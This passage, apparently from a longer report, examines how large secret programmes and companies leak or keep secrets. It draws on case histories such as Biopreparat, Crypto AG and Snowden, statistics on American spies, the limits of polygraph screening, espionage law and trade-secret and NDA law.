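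The sample is also biased towards famous cases. Ultra is famous partly because it stayed secret so long, and Venona because it exposed Soviet spies, including some in the Manhattan Project. Historians have nothing like the Venona telegrams for the 1980s, so the F-117 programme may look more secure than the Manhattan Project partly because nobody has read the messages that would reveal any spies in it.

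Four cases can disprove a rule, such as the idea that a secret is safe with a small enough team, but they cannot show how much each factor matters. Any pattern drawn from them needs testing on other programmes.

### A banned weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, which bans the development of germ weapons, it was already expanding its own programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret 1971 edict that ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that would apply genetic engineering to weapons. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, put its staff at about 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. He estimated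 that the whole Soviet programme employed about 70,000.

Officially, few of these people knew its purpose. At Vector, a virus research institute, only 30 of 4,200 staff were cleared for offensive work. The rest were told that the institute did civilian research or, if they had some clearance, that it was preparing defences against germ attack. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only a very naive person could have missed what the work was for. The number of people at Vector who knew the secret could therefore be 30 or a large part of the staff.

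Western governments had been suspicious since an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they knew little. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists, 2012), a review of the standard history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports their judgement that American intelligence on the subject was meagre and often dubious in the 1970s and only slightly better in the 1980s. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in 1989 and revealed an effort ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Chas (2022) credits him and Alibek, who defected in 1992, with bringing the full extent of the programme to light.

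Sixteen years is a long time to keep so large a secret, but it could have lasted that long under Grimes's model. If all 9,000 scientists and engineers had known throughout, the secret would have had about a 55 percent chance of surviving at his low leak rate and practically none at his high one. Soviet scientists also risked more by talking than the American employees on whom those rates are based, and they had fewer outsiders to tell.

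Biopreparat only partly fits the pattern from the four cases. The rival had an appeal, but Western services do not seem to have recruited insiders. Pasechnik had his own reason to feel deceived. According to his Guardian obituary (2001), the defence ministry offered him a laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, supposedly for basic research. He discovered its real purpose only once it was running. The Soviet state was also weakening when he and Alibek left, which must have made leaving easier.

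Staff in the military half of the programme have kept quiet much better. Alibek estimated that the defence ministry's five institutes employed about 15,000 people. Zilinskas writes that none of the officers and officials who ran the military programme has spoken of it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. The ministry told its scientists about the treaty and justified breaking it by claiming that the Americans were cheating too, whereas Biopreparat's scientists say that nobody told them about the treaty. People may keep a disreputable secret more willingly if they have heard a justification from the start, but the military staff were also under closer control, and Russia still treats disclosure as a crime. Even so, much of what outsiders know about the programme's planning comes from details that military scientists let slip while working or relaxing with people from Biopreparat.

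Western governments learned of the violation before the public did, and for a few years they helped to keep it secret. The British and American governments complained to Moscow privately in 1990, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992. Zilinskas records that a British newspaper first identified Pasechnik in 1994.

### A company whose staff did not know who owned it

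Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, used internal American and German histories to show that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The NSA designed circuits whose output looked random but repeated often enough for its computers to find the pattern. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines.

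Crypto had more than 180 employees at the end of the 1960s and more than 250 a few years later, but hardly any of them knew the secret. Only one member of the new board, Sture Nyberg, knew that the CIA was involved. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the owners behind shares that carried no names. When Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, he did not know his machines were rigged, so he could not have confessed it.

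These precautions worked on some governments but not on others. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never became customers. By the late 1960s, French, West German and other European services had heard about or guessed the arrangement with American intelligence. Many other governments kept buying despite incriminating letters that became public in the 1970s, careless remarks by President Reagan and the publicity over the salesman's arrest. The BND decided the risk of exposure was too great and left. According to the Crypto Museum, the CIA was the sole owner from June 1994. The CIA sold the company's assets in 2018.

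The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that people had long known about the rigging and that only the documents were new. He is right about the rigging, but suspicion did not stop most customers from buying. The proof came from the CIA's own 96-page history of the operation, written in 2004, which someone gave to journalists.

Crypto AG separates a rival's attention from its ability to recruit spies, which the four main cases did not do. Moscow and Beijing seem to have protected themselves by being suspicious of the company, without having a spy in it. The case also supports compartmentation more strongly than any of the four. An owner can limit a secret to very few people when only a few designers need to understand it to do the work, which was not true of the atomic bomb.

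### An administrator's access at the NSA

Edward Snowden was a contractor who looked after computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), he removed more than 1.5 million classified documents. He began downloading them in bulk in mid-2012. He used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' drives and obtained their credentials by misleading them. In May 2013 he told his supervisor that he needed treatment for epilepsy, then flew to Hong Kong. Newspapers began publishing the documents' contents in June 2013.

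Like Weisband and Koval, Snowden had a job that took him across compartments, but he could copy far more than they could. The nearly 4,000 pages that Moscow received from its source "Kemp" were a large amount for the 1940s. The NSA's need-to-know rules limited what Snowden was supposed to read, but his job gave him the means to get around them. In a computerized organization, the people who maintain the systems may therefore be the most important holders of its secrets, even if they understand little of what the systems store.

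The figure of 1.5 million is an official estimate of what Snowden took, and he did not publish nearly that many. He denies giving the whole collection to anyone. In December 2016 the House Intelligence Committee released its full review, with classified passages blacked out, in which it claims that he has been in contact with Russian intelligence since he reached Moscow. A critic writing for Common Dreams (2016) had called the summary, published three months before the full review, "aggressively dishonest". The committee's staff interviewed neither Snowden nor his co-workers. The public learned the secret, but whether Russia learned more is still in dispute.

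No public evidence shows that a rival recruited Snowden before he left. He said he was exposing illegitimate surveillance. The committee replied that his mass downloads began two weeks after a reprimand at work, and eight months before the congressional testimony he later called his breaking point. It found no sign that he had taken his objections to an oversight official. He may have had both a grievance and a conviction. Either way, Soviet-style recruitment is too narrow an explanation for why insiders disclose, since Snowden thought the public had a right to the secret, while people in the four main cases thought Moscow did.

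### A secret printed in a newspaper

On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known of Japan's plans in advance. It named the Japanese ships in detail. The Navy had learned of the plans by reading JN-25, the Japanese fleet's main code. Prados (2017) traces the story to a secret dispatch that Admiral Chester Nimitz sent on 31 May. Stanley Johnston, a *Tribune* reporter whose ship had sunk in an earlier battle, was going home on a transport that received the dispatch. He first said that he had overheard officers discussing the Japanese ships, then that he had found a list of them on a table. Navy analysts found that the article repeated the dispatch's mistakes.

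The *Tribune* article did not mention codes, but others soon did. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article (2007), the broadcaster Walter Winchell told his audience on 5 July that intercepted messages had twice changed the fate of the world. Two days later he wrote in his column that the *Tribune* had allegedly credited the victory to the Navy's reading of Japanese messages. The government then took the *Tribune* case to a grand jury, which drew more attention to it. Admiral Ernest King refused to let naval intelligence officers testify, so the jurors never learned why the *Tribune* article mattered, and they declined to indict anyone. Around the end of August, Congressman Holland said in the House that the article had told Japan its code was broken. A New Zealand newspaper reported his speech (*Enemy's Lost Code*, Papers Past).

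Japan changed the code on 15 August, and American codebreakers needed nearly four months to read it again. The codebreakers at Pearl Harbor blamed the *Tribune*, but the historian Elliot Carlson disagrees. *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code* (Rosenberg-Douglas, 2017), published in the *Tribune* itself, reports his finding that the Japanese navy routinely changed parts of JN-25 every few months and that none of the changes was connected with the story. He argues that the Japanese would have replaced the whole system if they had known that it was broken, and they never did.

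Carlson is probably right that Japan did not realize what had happened, but his argument is not conclusive. Germany suspected a break in Enigma, changed its procedures and kept the machine, so a worried navy may tighten a code without abandoning it. Still, nobody has produced evidence that Japanese intelligence noticed the article. The FBI found that Japanese diplomats and businessmen had very little access to newspapers before they left the United States on 18 June.

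An American newspaper with a large circulation had printed enough to compromise the Navy's most valuable source, yet the source apparently survived. This was more luck than discipline, since the Navy had let a reporter get hold of the dispatch. A leak does its worst damage only when the rival reads it, understands it and can persuade its own commanders to act. In 1943 Germany had an agent's report about naval Enigma but failed to persuade its commanders to act on it.

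### What comparing cases cannot settle

Some of these verdicts are more certain than others. The Allies captured German officers and files in 1945, so historians can be fairly confident that Germany did not know the extent of the damage to Enigma. Russia's military biological laboratories are still closed, and nobody outside Russia can check what Moscow learned about the F-117. New evidence can show that a secret thought safe was stolen, as the late identification of Oscar Seborer did for one more part of the Manhattan Project. It rarely shows the opposite, so any count of successes is likely to shrink over time.

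The cases also cannot supply a rate of failure, because the number of people who held the secrets is so uncertain. They cannot fully separate factors that tend to occur together, either. A state that attracts volunteers usually employs skilled officers to receive them, and a programme that breaks a treaty is both more tightly guarded and more likely to trouble its staff. Zilinskas explains that Soviet officials classified germ weapons above nuclear ones because germ weapons were about to become illegal.

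Case histories also leave out most of the people who could have disclosed a secret and did not. Oppenheimer had Communist friends but apparently never helped Moscow, and other NSA administrators had presumably received reprimands and disliked some of what they saw. A study of Fuchs or Snowden alone cannot show how much conviction or resentment raises the risk of disclosure. That would require comparing people who disclosed secrets with colleagues who had the same access, beliefs and complaints but stayed silent.

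## Records of spies and leakers, and what criminal penalties deter

The fullest public record of American spies is a database of espionage cases that the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office, has kept for about 30 years. It also leaves out the colleagues who stayed silent, but it covers many more people than any set of case histories. Herbig (2017) used it to describe 209 offenders in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*. She relied on open sources and included some people whom no court had convicted, such as defectors and suspects who killed themselves before trial.

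### Who offended

Herbig grouped the offenders by the year they began, since a person's decision to spy depends partly on the time they live in.

| | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Passed information | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Had no clearance at the start | 18% | 28% | 43% |
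| Received no money, where pay is known | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Prison term under five years | 12% | 21% | 42% |
| Life sentences | 11 people | 6 people | 4 people |

Among spies who began after 1989, volunteers outnumbered recruits by about three to two. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27 recruits, and friends or relatives recruited the other 11. These 11 cases fit Erickson's point that secret groups grow out of earlier ties. Money was scarce, and nobody who began after 1989 is known to have made a million dollars, as four earlier spies had. Across all three periods, the authorities caught about half of the unpaid spies before they could hand anything over, and another quarter acted for a cause or another country and did not ask for money.

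For the recent group, Herbig's summary lists money at 28 percent and divided loyalties, meaning a stronger commitment to another country or cause, at 22 percent. These are shares of the 134 motives that her coders recorded, and many people had more than one. Of the 67 people, 37 had money among their motives and 30 had divided loyalties. Money was the main motive for 25 people and divided loyalties for 24. The coders had to judge motives from published accounts, and spies often describe their motives more favorably after their arrest.

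Herbig finds the fall in long spying careers heartening. In the recent group, 21 percent spied for less than a year, 33 percent spied for one to five years, and 28 percent were stopped before passing anything. But the data may overstate the fall, because they omit anyone who began in, say, 2012 and was still spying undetected in 2015. Long careers also take the longest to come to light. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez, later a US government lawyer, in 1983, and the public learned of her case only in 2013. Victor Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador, admitted in 2024 that he had worked for Cuba for decades.

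The mix of offences also changed, so the shorter sentences do not prove that courts became more lenient towards spies. Herbig classes 95 percent of the 1980s group, but only 78 percent of the recent group, as classic spies, meaning people who gave controlled defence information to a foreign government. Officials had begun to treat more leaks, breaches of export controls and undeclared work for foreign governments as espionage.

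### How rare is a spy?

Sixty-seven offenders in 26 years is about 2.6 a year. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, 4,249,053 people were eligible for access to classified information on 1 October 2015. That is about 0.6 known new offenders per million eligible people per year, or 0.9 per million counting only the 2,865,402 people who had access that day.

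The denominator, the number of people with security clearances, is uncertain for the earlier years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* puts it at 4.9 million in 2012 and describes that count as only the third official one ever made. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) puts it at 4,243,937 in October 2019, almost the same as in 2015.

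The numerator includes 29 offenders, out of 67, who held no clearance when they began. Some had an accomplice with access, while others remembered secrets from an earlier job or passed on unclassified information for a foreign government. In the 1980s Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a firm that transcribed secret congressional testimony, took home papers he was supposed to destroy. Excluding everyone without a clearance, and one person whose status is unknown, cuts the rate to about one in three million.

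That figure is a minimum for cleared people. It omits uncaught spies, cases that agencies settled quietly, and nearly all leaks. Herbig records only seven cases since 1990 in which Americans gave secrets to the public or the press, or tried to. The real number must be much higher, because American officials leak routinely, as Pozen describes.

Based on the 2015 figures, people with Top Secret clearances became known offenders at about five times the rate of people with lower clearances. Of the recent offenders, 26 had a Top Secret clearance or higher and 11 had a Secret one, although about twice as many Americans held the lower clearances. People with higher clearances have more to sell, though investigators may also watch them more closely.

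At a rate of 0.6 known spies per million cleared people per year, an organization with 5,000 cleared staff would have about a 3 percent chance of producing one within ten years. If the true rate were ten times as high, the chance would be about 26 percent. Even that estimate would be far too low for an organization targeted by a capable rival. Los Alamos had four known Soviet spies among a couple of thousand staff in about three years, roughly a thousand times the modern average. Most of the four million people with clearances today hold secrets that no foreign service is trying hard to get.

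### Why screening finds so few of them

Suppose that one of 5,000 employees is a spy, and that a test flags every spy but also flags 1 percent of innocent employees. The test will flag the spy and about 50 innocent employees. Each person flagged has only about a one in 51 chance of being guilty, and investigators still have to find out which of them is the spy.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is a serious security risk. A test set to catch 80 percent of these people would also flag about 200 innocent employees for each one it caught, even with an accuracy that the Council thought polygraphs very unlikely to reach in practice. The Council called the evidence behind the polygraph "scanty and scientifically weak".

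An agency can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger polygraph reaction before it flags anyone, but it then misses most spies. After the FBI arrested its own analyst Robert Hanssen in 2001 for spying for Moscow, it tested about 700 staff and left fewer than 1 percent of the cases unresolved. The Council calculated that Hanssen would probably have passed such a test three times in 15 years without using any tricks. The CIA had instead flagged too many people. At one point it had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some officers were in limbo for years. Cuba also prepared its spies for the test, giving Velazquez and her recruit Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, practice polygraphs during their training.

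The same test is much more useful once investigators have a lead. In one of the Council's examples, a person who fails has an 81 percent chance of being guilty if half of those tested are guilty, but only a 0.4 percent chance if one in 1,000 is. An organization may therefore gain more by looking for evidence that information has gone missing than by testing everyone more often. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) argues that measures against espionage should have benefits that exceed their costs. Mass screening is hard to justify by that standard when many loyal people lose their jobs because of it.

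Background checks have the same statistical problem, and they also happen too early. In 2015 the CIA refused clearances in 8.5 percent of its initial cases, but nobody can tell how many of those applicants would have betrayed anything. Bunn and Sagan (2014) point out in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that many insiders who stole from guarded sites gave no sign of dishonesty until long after they were hired.

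### Warnings that nobody acted on

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear sites, and much of it concerns people who noticed a problem and did nothing. Their most extreme case is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers to colleagues and superiors. Removing him would have required a long, tedious procedure, and the Army was short of officers with his training. He was also about to transfer, so his superiors could leave the problem to the next base. They wrote him favourable reviews. The Army kept more detailed files only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved.

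The FBI-led teams that had seen his emails to a well-known extremist did no better. Offices in San Diego and Washington each believed the other was monitoring his messages. The Washington office checked only his formal reviews, which were all positive. Organizations that restrict information for security reasons are especially prone to this kind of failure, because people who each know part of a warning may have no way to compare what they know.

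A violent attack is an imperfect guide to how secrets get out, but a later leak followed a similar course. Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence he did not need for his job and told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some members of his unit had deliberately not reported what they knew. A judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

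Missed signs are easy to overrate. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the culprits had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, and 92 percent had acted after a setback at work such as a dismissal or demotion. The study started from known saboteurs, so it does not measure how many harmless employees had also worried someone. If 5 percent of the 5,000 staff in the earlier example worry someone in a given year, their managers have 250 people to consider in looking for one spy. The sensible response to most of them is help or a conversation. Bunn and Sagan recommend restraining bullying managers and having complaint procedures that lead to action. Both measures are cheap and do not require anyone to guess who the spy is. They admit that nobody knows how much discontent contributes to the most serious offences.

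### What the criminal law covers

The main American law against spying and leaking is the Espionage Act of 1917. *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson, 2017) traces it to the explosion that German agents caused at a munitions depot in Jersey City harbour in July 1916. Congress has since added narrower laws to protect information about codes and nuclear weapons. British law treats officials who leak separately from people who work for a foreign power.

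| Law | Main offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, section 793 | Giving defence information to someone not entitled to it | 10 years per count |
| Espionage Act, section 794 | Giving it to a foreign government, intending or having reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help that government | Life, or death in some cases |
| Espionage Act, section 798 | Disclosing or publishing classified information about codes or intercepted communications | 10 years per count |
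| Atomic Energy Act | Passing on nuclear weapons data to harm the United States or help another country | Life |
| Official Secrets Act 1989 (UK) | Unauthorized disclosure by officials and contractors in areas such as defence and intelligence | 2 years |
| National Security Act 2023 (UK) | Obtaining or disclosing protected information for a foreign power | Life |

The older sections of the Espionage Act do not mention classification, which Herbig dates to 1940. Under them, prosecutors have to prove that the information concerned national defence and that the defendant had a guilty state of mind. Section 798, from 1950, is simpler to use. If a defendant knowingly disclosed classified information about codebreaking, the government does not have to show that the disclosure did any harm. That law did not exist in 1942, when officials failed to indict anyone over the *Chicago Tribune*'s Midway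 story.

The Atomic Energy Act covers information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the Act to obtain a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The order could not stop other people from working out the same ideas, and the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

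Agencies can also act before publication. CIA officers sign an agreement to submit their writing for review. Frank Snepp, a former officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still let the government take all his earnings from the book because he had broken the agreement. This remedy is civil, so the government needs no jury verdict and does not have to identify a secret in court. But it has little effect on an author who does not want money, and none on an anonymous source.

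Britain's 1911 Official Secrets Act made it a crime for officials to disclose almost any official information, however trivial. In 1985 a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had given a member of parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, although the judge had told the jurors that the public interest was no defence. The 1989 Act replaced the broad offence with narrower ones covering specific categories of information. Most defendants are guilty under it only if the disclosure was damaging, but members of the intelligence services commit an offence by disclosing anything about their work. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the old espionage laws and also covers trade secrets obtained for a foreign power. Parliament left the 1989 Act in force, so an official can be imprisoned for up to two years for giving a document to a newspaper and for life for giving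 it to a foreign intelligence service.

### The problem of holding a trial

To convict someone of giving away a secret, prosecutors usually have to persuade a jury that the secret was real and important. Doing so may confirm its accuracy to the rival who received it, or reveal how investigators found the culprit. Fear of such disclosures helped keep Theodore Hall and William Weisband from being charged with espionage. Defendants can exploit this fear by threatening to reveal other secrets in court, a tactic known as graymail.

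Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. Before trial, defendants must give notice of any classified information they expect to reveal. The judge then decides in a closed hearing whether the information is relevant. If it is, the government may offer a summary or an agreed statement of facts instead. The judge accepts the substitute if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If the judge rejects it, the government must either disclose the secret or risk the dismissal of some or all of the charges.

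The Act helps most by letting prosecutors learn before a trial which secrets it would expose. It is much less useful when the secret is the main evidence, as the Venona telegrams would have been against Hall. An American court cannot convict people on evidence that neither they nor the jury may see, and the Constitution gives defendants the right to a public trial. British judges have more freedom to close the courtroom. In 1961, after a largely secret hearing, a judge sentenced George Blake, an MI6 officer who had spied for Moscow, to 42 years in prison.

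Many American cases never reach a jury. Herbig reports that prosecutors often agree to lesser charges because they want information, lack enough evidence, or want to keep secret methods out of court. These bargains protect secrets, but an offender's sentence may be far below the maximum. Since 2001 prosecutors have also made more use of a law against acting as an unregistered foreign agent, which requires less proof of intent than the Espionage Act.

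Bargains can also uncover other spies. Montes's cooperation after her guilty plea led the FBI to Velazquez. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who bought military secrets for China, had his sentence cut from more than 15 years to five, partly because he helped convict one of his sources. So even if long maximum sentences deter nobody, they give prosecutors something to offer in exchange for cooperation.

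### Whether the threat of prison works

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on ordinary crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters much more consistently than the length of the sentence. Making long sentences longer adds little. People therefore do not seem to respond as economists often assume, with deterrence equal to the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. If they did, a 50 percent chance of two years in prison would deter as much as a 5 percent chance of 20. Nobody has comparable evidence for espionage, where cases are few and nobody knows what share of spies get caught.

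The evidence on individual spies mostly agrees with Nagin. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, was one of Kuo's sources. A hidden FBI camera filmed Bergersen telling Kuo he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a classified report. He then sat in the car while Kuo copied parts of the report in a restaurant. He knew the penalty but evidently did not expect to receive it.

Hanssen was equally convinced that he could "get away with it", according to a Justice Department finding that Bunn and Sagan quote. Yet he took the risk of detection seriously. He searched the FBI's own database for his name, changed how he contacted the Russians when he felt in danger, and avoided jobs that would have required a polygraph. Closer monitoring of employees' database searches might have worried him more than a harsher sentence.

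Other offenders hardly weigh the risk. A researcher cited by Herbig interviewed convicted spies and found that some had urgent money troubles and could not plan far enough ahead to solve them legally. A prison term that might begin years later is a weak threat to someone who needs cash this month. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife, Gwendolyn, were instead motivated by political conviction, and spied for Cuba for three decades without pay. People like them, and some leakers, may accept prison as a consequence of doing what they think is right.

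Publicity about the FBI's methods has had a limited effect. Newspapers have often reported that the FBI watches the embassies of likely buyers, yet 13 of the 56 offenders after 1989 whose first step is known (23 percent) began by contacting an embassy, down from 39 percent in the 1980s. Some would-be spies may have given up the idea, but others probably chose a safer route, such as the internet.

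The people in these records all broke the law, so they are poor evidence of how well it deters everyone else. More than four million Americans are eligible to see secrets, and many of them must have debts, grudges or foreign relatives, yet very few are known to have spied or leaked. Penalties may be part of the reason, but an indebted sergeant who considers selling secrets to an embassy and decides against it leaves no record. The low numbers could equally reflect loyalty, habit or the lack of a buyer, and no country with similar secrets has abolished its penalties, so there is no case without them to compare.

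The history of Ultra is some evidence that the law restrains people. Masterman was willing to reveal a secret, but he published in America to avoid a British trial under the Official Secrets Act. He and the Bletchley veterans who waited for Winterbotham to publish first had reputations to lose and would have been easy to identify as authors. The threat of prison is probably most effective on people like them. It is least effective against anonymous sources, whom investigators seldom find, and against anyone who has already decided that disclosure is a duty.

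## Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law as deterrents

A private company can sue an employee who gives away its methods, withhold money from them or ask a prosecutor to act, but it cannot imprison them itself. It can identify the person more easily than a government looking for an anonymous leaker can, because an engineer who takes a secret to a competitor usually works there under their own name.

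### What an employer can threaten

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which an employee promises not to reveal or misuse the employer's confidential information. A non-competition clause stops the employee from joining or founding a rival for some time after leaving. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer.

Trade-secret law also binds people who have signed nothing. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue under federal law. Most earlier lawsuits relied on state law.

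| Instrument | What it covers | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure agreement | Revealing or using confidential information | Dismissal, damages, a court order |
| Non-competition clause | Working for or founding a rival | A court order against taking the job |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticizing the employer | Damages, or loss of severance pay |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Acquiring, revealing or using a trade secret improperly | A court order, seizure of copies, and damages, plus up to double those damages for wilful and malicious theft |
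| Economic Espionage Act, theft for profit | Taking a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner | 10 years in prison; for a company, a fine of $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |
| Economic Espionage Act, theft for a foreign government | Taking a trade secret to benefit a foreign state or its agents | 15 years and $5 million; for an organization, $10 million or three times the value, whichever is greater |

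The two crimes differ in the intent that prosecutors must prove. For the more serious one, the defendant must have meant to help a foreign government or known that the theft would do so. For the lesser one, the defendant must have meant someone to profit, and must have meant or known that the owner would suffer. An engineer who steals for a foreign company may face only the lesser charge, because the company is not automatically part of its government.

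California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, has voided employee non-compete clauses since 1872. Since 2024 its ban has also covered contracts signed in other states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most such clauses nationally in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. Whether the clauses are enforceable outside California still depends on state law.

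### Reasonable measures and honest discovery

A company cannot claim a formula as a trade secret unless it has taken reasonable measures to protect it, but the law gives no fixed list of those measures. The law firm Mintz (2026) advises companies to grant access by role, store trade secrets apart from ordinary business records, log who opens them and mark them as confidential. According to OpenStax's textbook chapter *The Secrecy Requirement*, a company may have trouble proving reasonable efforts if it wrote security rules but did not follow them.

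Trade-secret law punishes breaches of confidence and other improper ways of getting information. Neither it nor a confidentiality agreement stops a competitor from working out the same method independently, or from buying the product and taking it apart, and then using or publishing what it finds. A patent can stop even an independent inventor, but the owner has to publish the invention and loses the protection after about twenty years.

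### Who ends up in court

Almeling, Snyder and colleagues (2011) coded 394 federal cases with written rulings for *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts*. They drew 273 cases from a random quarter of the search results for 1950 to 2007 and included all 121 relevant cases from 2008. In more than 85 percent of the cases, the accused was an employee or business partner of the trade secret's owner, or had help from one. Only 9 percent of the 2008 cases involved an unrelated outsider. In a companion study of state courts, the figure for employees and business partners was 93 percent, according to the law firm Littler.

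Almeling and his co-authors, all lawyers who handled trade-secret cases, concluded that companies and Congress may worry too much about unknown thieves. Their data cannot support this conclusion because the data show whom companies sue, which may be very different from who steals from them. An owner can sue only someone it has identified and a court can reach, so the sample leaves out most successful hackers and foreign intelligence officers. Almeling and his co-authors acknowledge that many thefts never become disputes, and that many disputes never reach a written ruling.

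Courts often ruled against trade-secret owners. Owners who asked for an early order to stop someone from using a secret got it in 42 percent of cases against employees and 23 percent of cases against business partners. Accused parties who asked the court to rule for them without a trial won about half the time. In 30 percent of those wins, the court found that the owner had not taken reasonable measures to protect the secret.

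Contracts seem to help most in convincing a court that a secret's owner took reasonable measures to protect it. The odds of that finding were about 25 times as high if the owner had confidentiality agreements with employees, and about 43 times as high if it had them with business partners. Restricting access also helped. According to the study, overlap between the measures may have inflated these figures. Because the figures are based on court rulings, they don't show which precautions prevent theft.

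*Beyond the Headline Trends* (Rivera and Masarek, 2026) reports that federal trade-secret claims reached new highs in 2025. The increase might mean more theft, but companies may also own more valuable secrets or be more willing to sue.

### What stronger laws change

American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times, so economists can compare companies before and after it took effect. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, used an index of legal protection to study businesses' research spending from 1979 to 1998. The law was associated with 3.2 percent more research and development at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1 percent more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. Soap makers and industrial machinery companies showed no significant change.

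Png measured spending, not leaks. Companies may have invested more because they expected to lose fewer secrets, whether or not the law reduced leaks. States that adopted the law early may also have differed in other ways that affected spending. The effect is modest for a law meant to protect the results of research.

Some courts have gone further and restrained people who have not yet disclosed anything. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, an employer can stop a former employee from taking a job they could not do without using the employer's secrets. In 1995 an appeals court upheld an order that kept William Redmond, a former PepsiCo manager, out of a new job at Quaker Oats for about five months, even though he had not signed a non-compete clause. According to the legal blog Written Description (2018), California and many other states reject the doctrine. The 2016 Act lets each state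 decide whether to accept it.

In *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay compared the patents of inventors in states that adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine with those of unaffected inventors elsewhere. Innovation fell in the states that adopted the doctrine, which gave employers more power. The results fit better with inventors having less reason to impress other employers than with inventors combining fewer ideas because they changed jobs less, an explanation for which the researchers found no support. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation here because companies that can rely on secrecy may patent less.

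Non-competition clauses keep people in their jobs. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when its legislature repealed an older statute. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track inventors between employers and found that job changes in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to states that still refused to enforce the clauses. The effect was stronger for specialists in narrow fields. Hawaii banned the clauses for technology workers in 2015, and Balasubramanian and colleagues found that mobility then rose by about 11 percent.

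Each time a non-competition clause stops someone from joining a rival, it removes one chance for a secret to leak, but most people who change jobs probably take nothing that a court would call a trade secret. The clauses therefore restrain many harmless moves for each harmful one, and no study has measured how many leaks they prevent. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, argues that broad confidentiality terms may limit a worker's freedom to move as much as a non-competition clause does, and that narrowing them would leave the most valuable information protected by other laws.

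### What people said when their agreements weakened

The best evidence that NDAs keep people quiet comes from laws that weakened them. After the #MeToo movement exposed the use of NDAs to hide sexual harassment, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using employment contracts to conceal certain unlawful conduct. The laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020 and left trade secrets protected.

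Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied about 3.9 million reviews that workers posted on Glassdoor, a website for rating employers, between 2015 and mid-2021. Simply comparing the three states that changed their laws on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with other states would have been misleading, because the three passed other measures against harassment at the same time. The researchers therefore compared industries where NDAs were common with industries where they were rarer, before and after each law, and subtracted the same difference in states that had not changed their laws.

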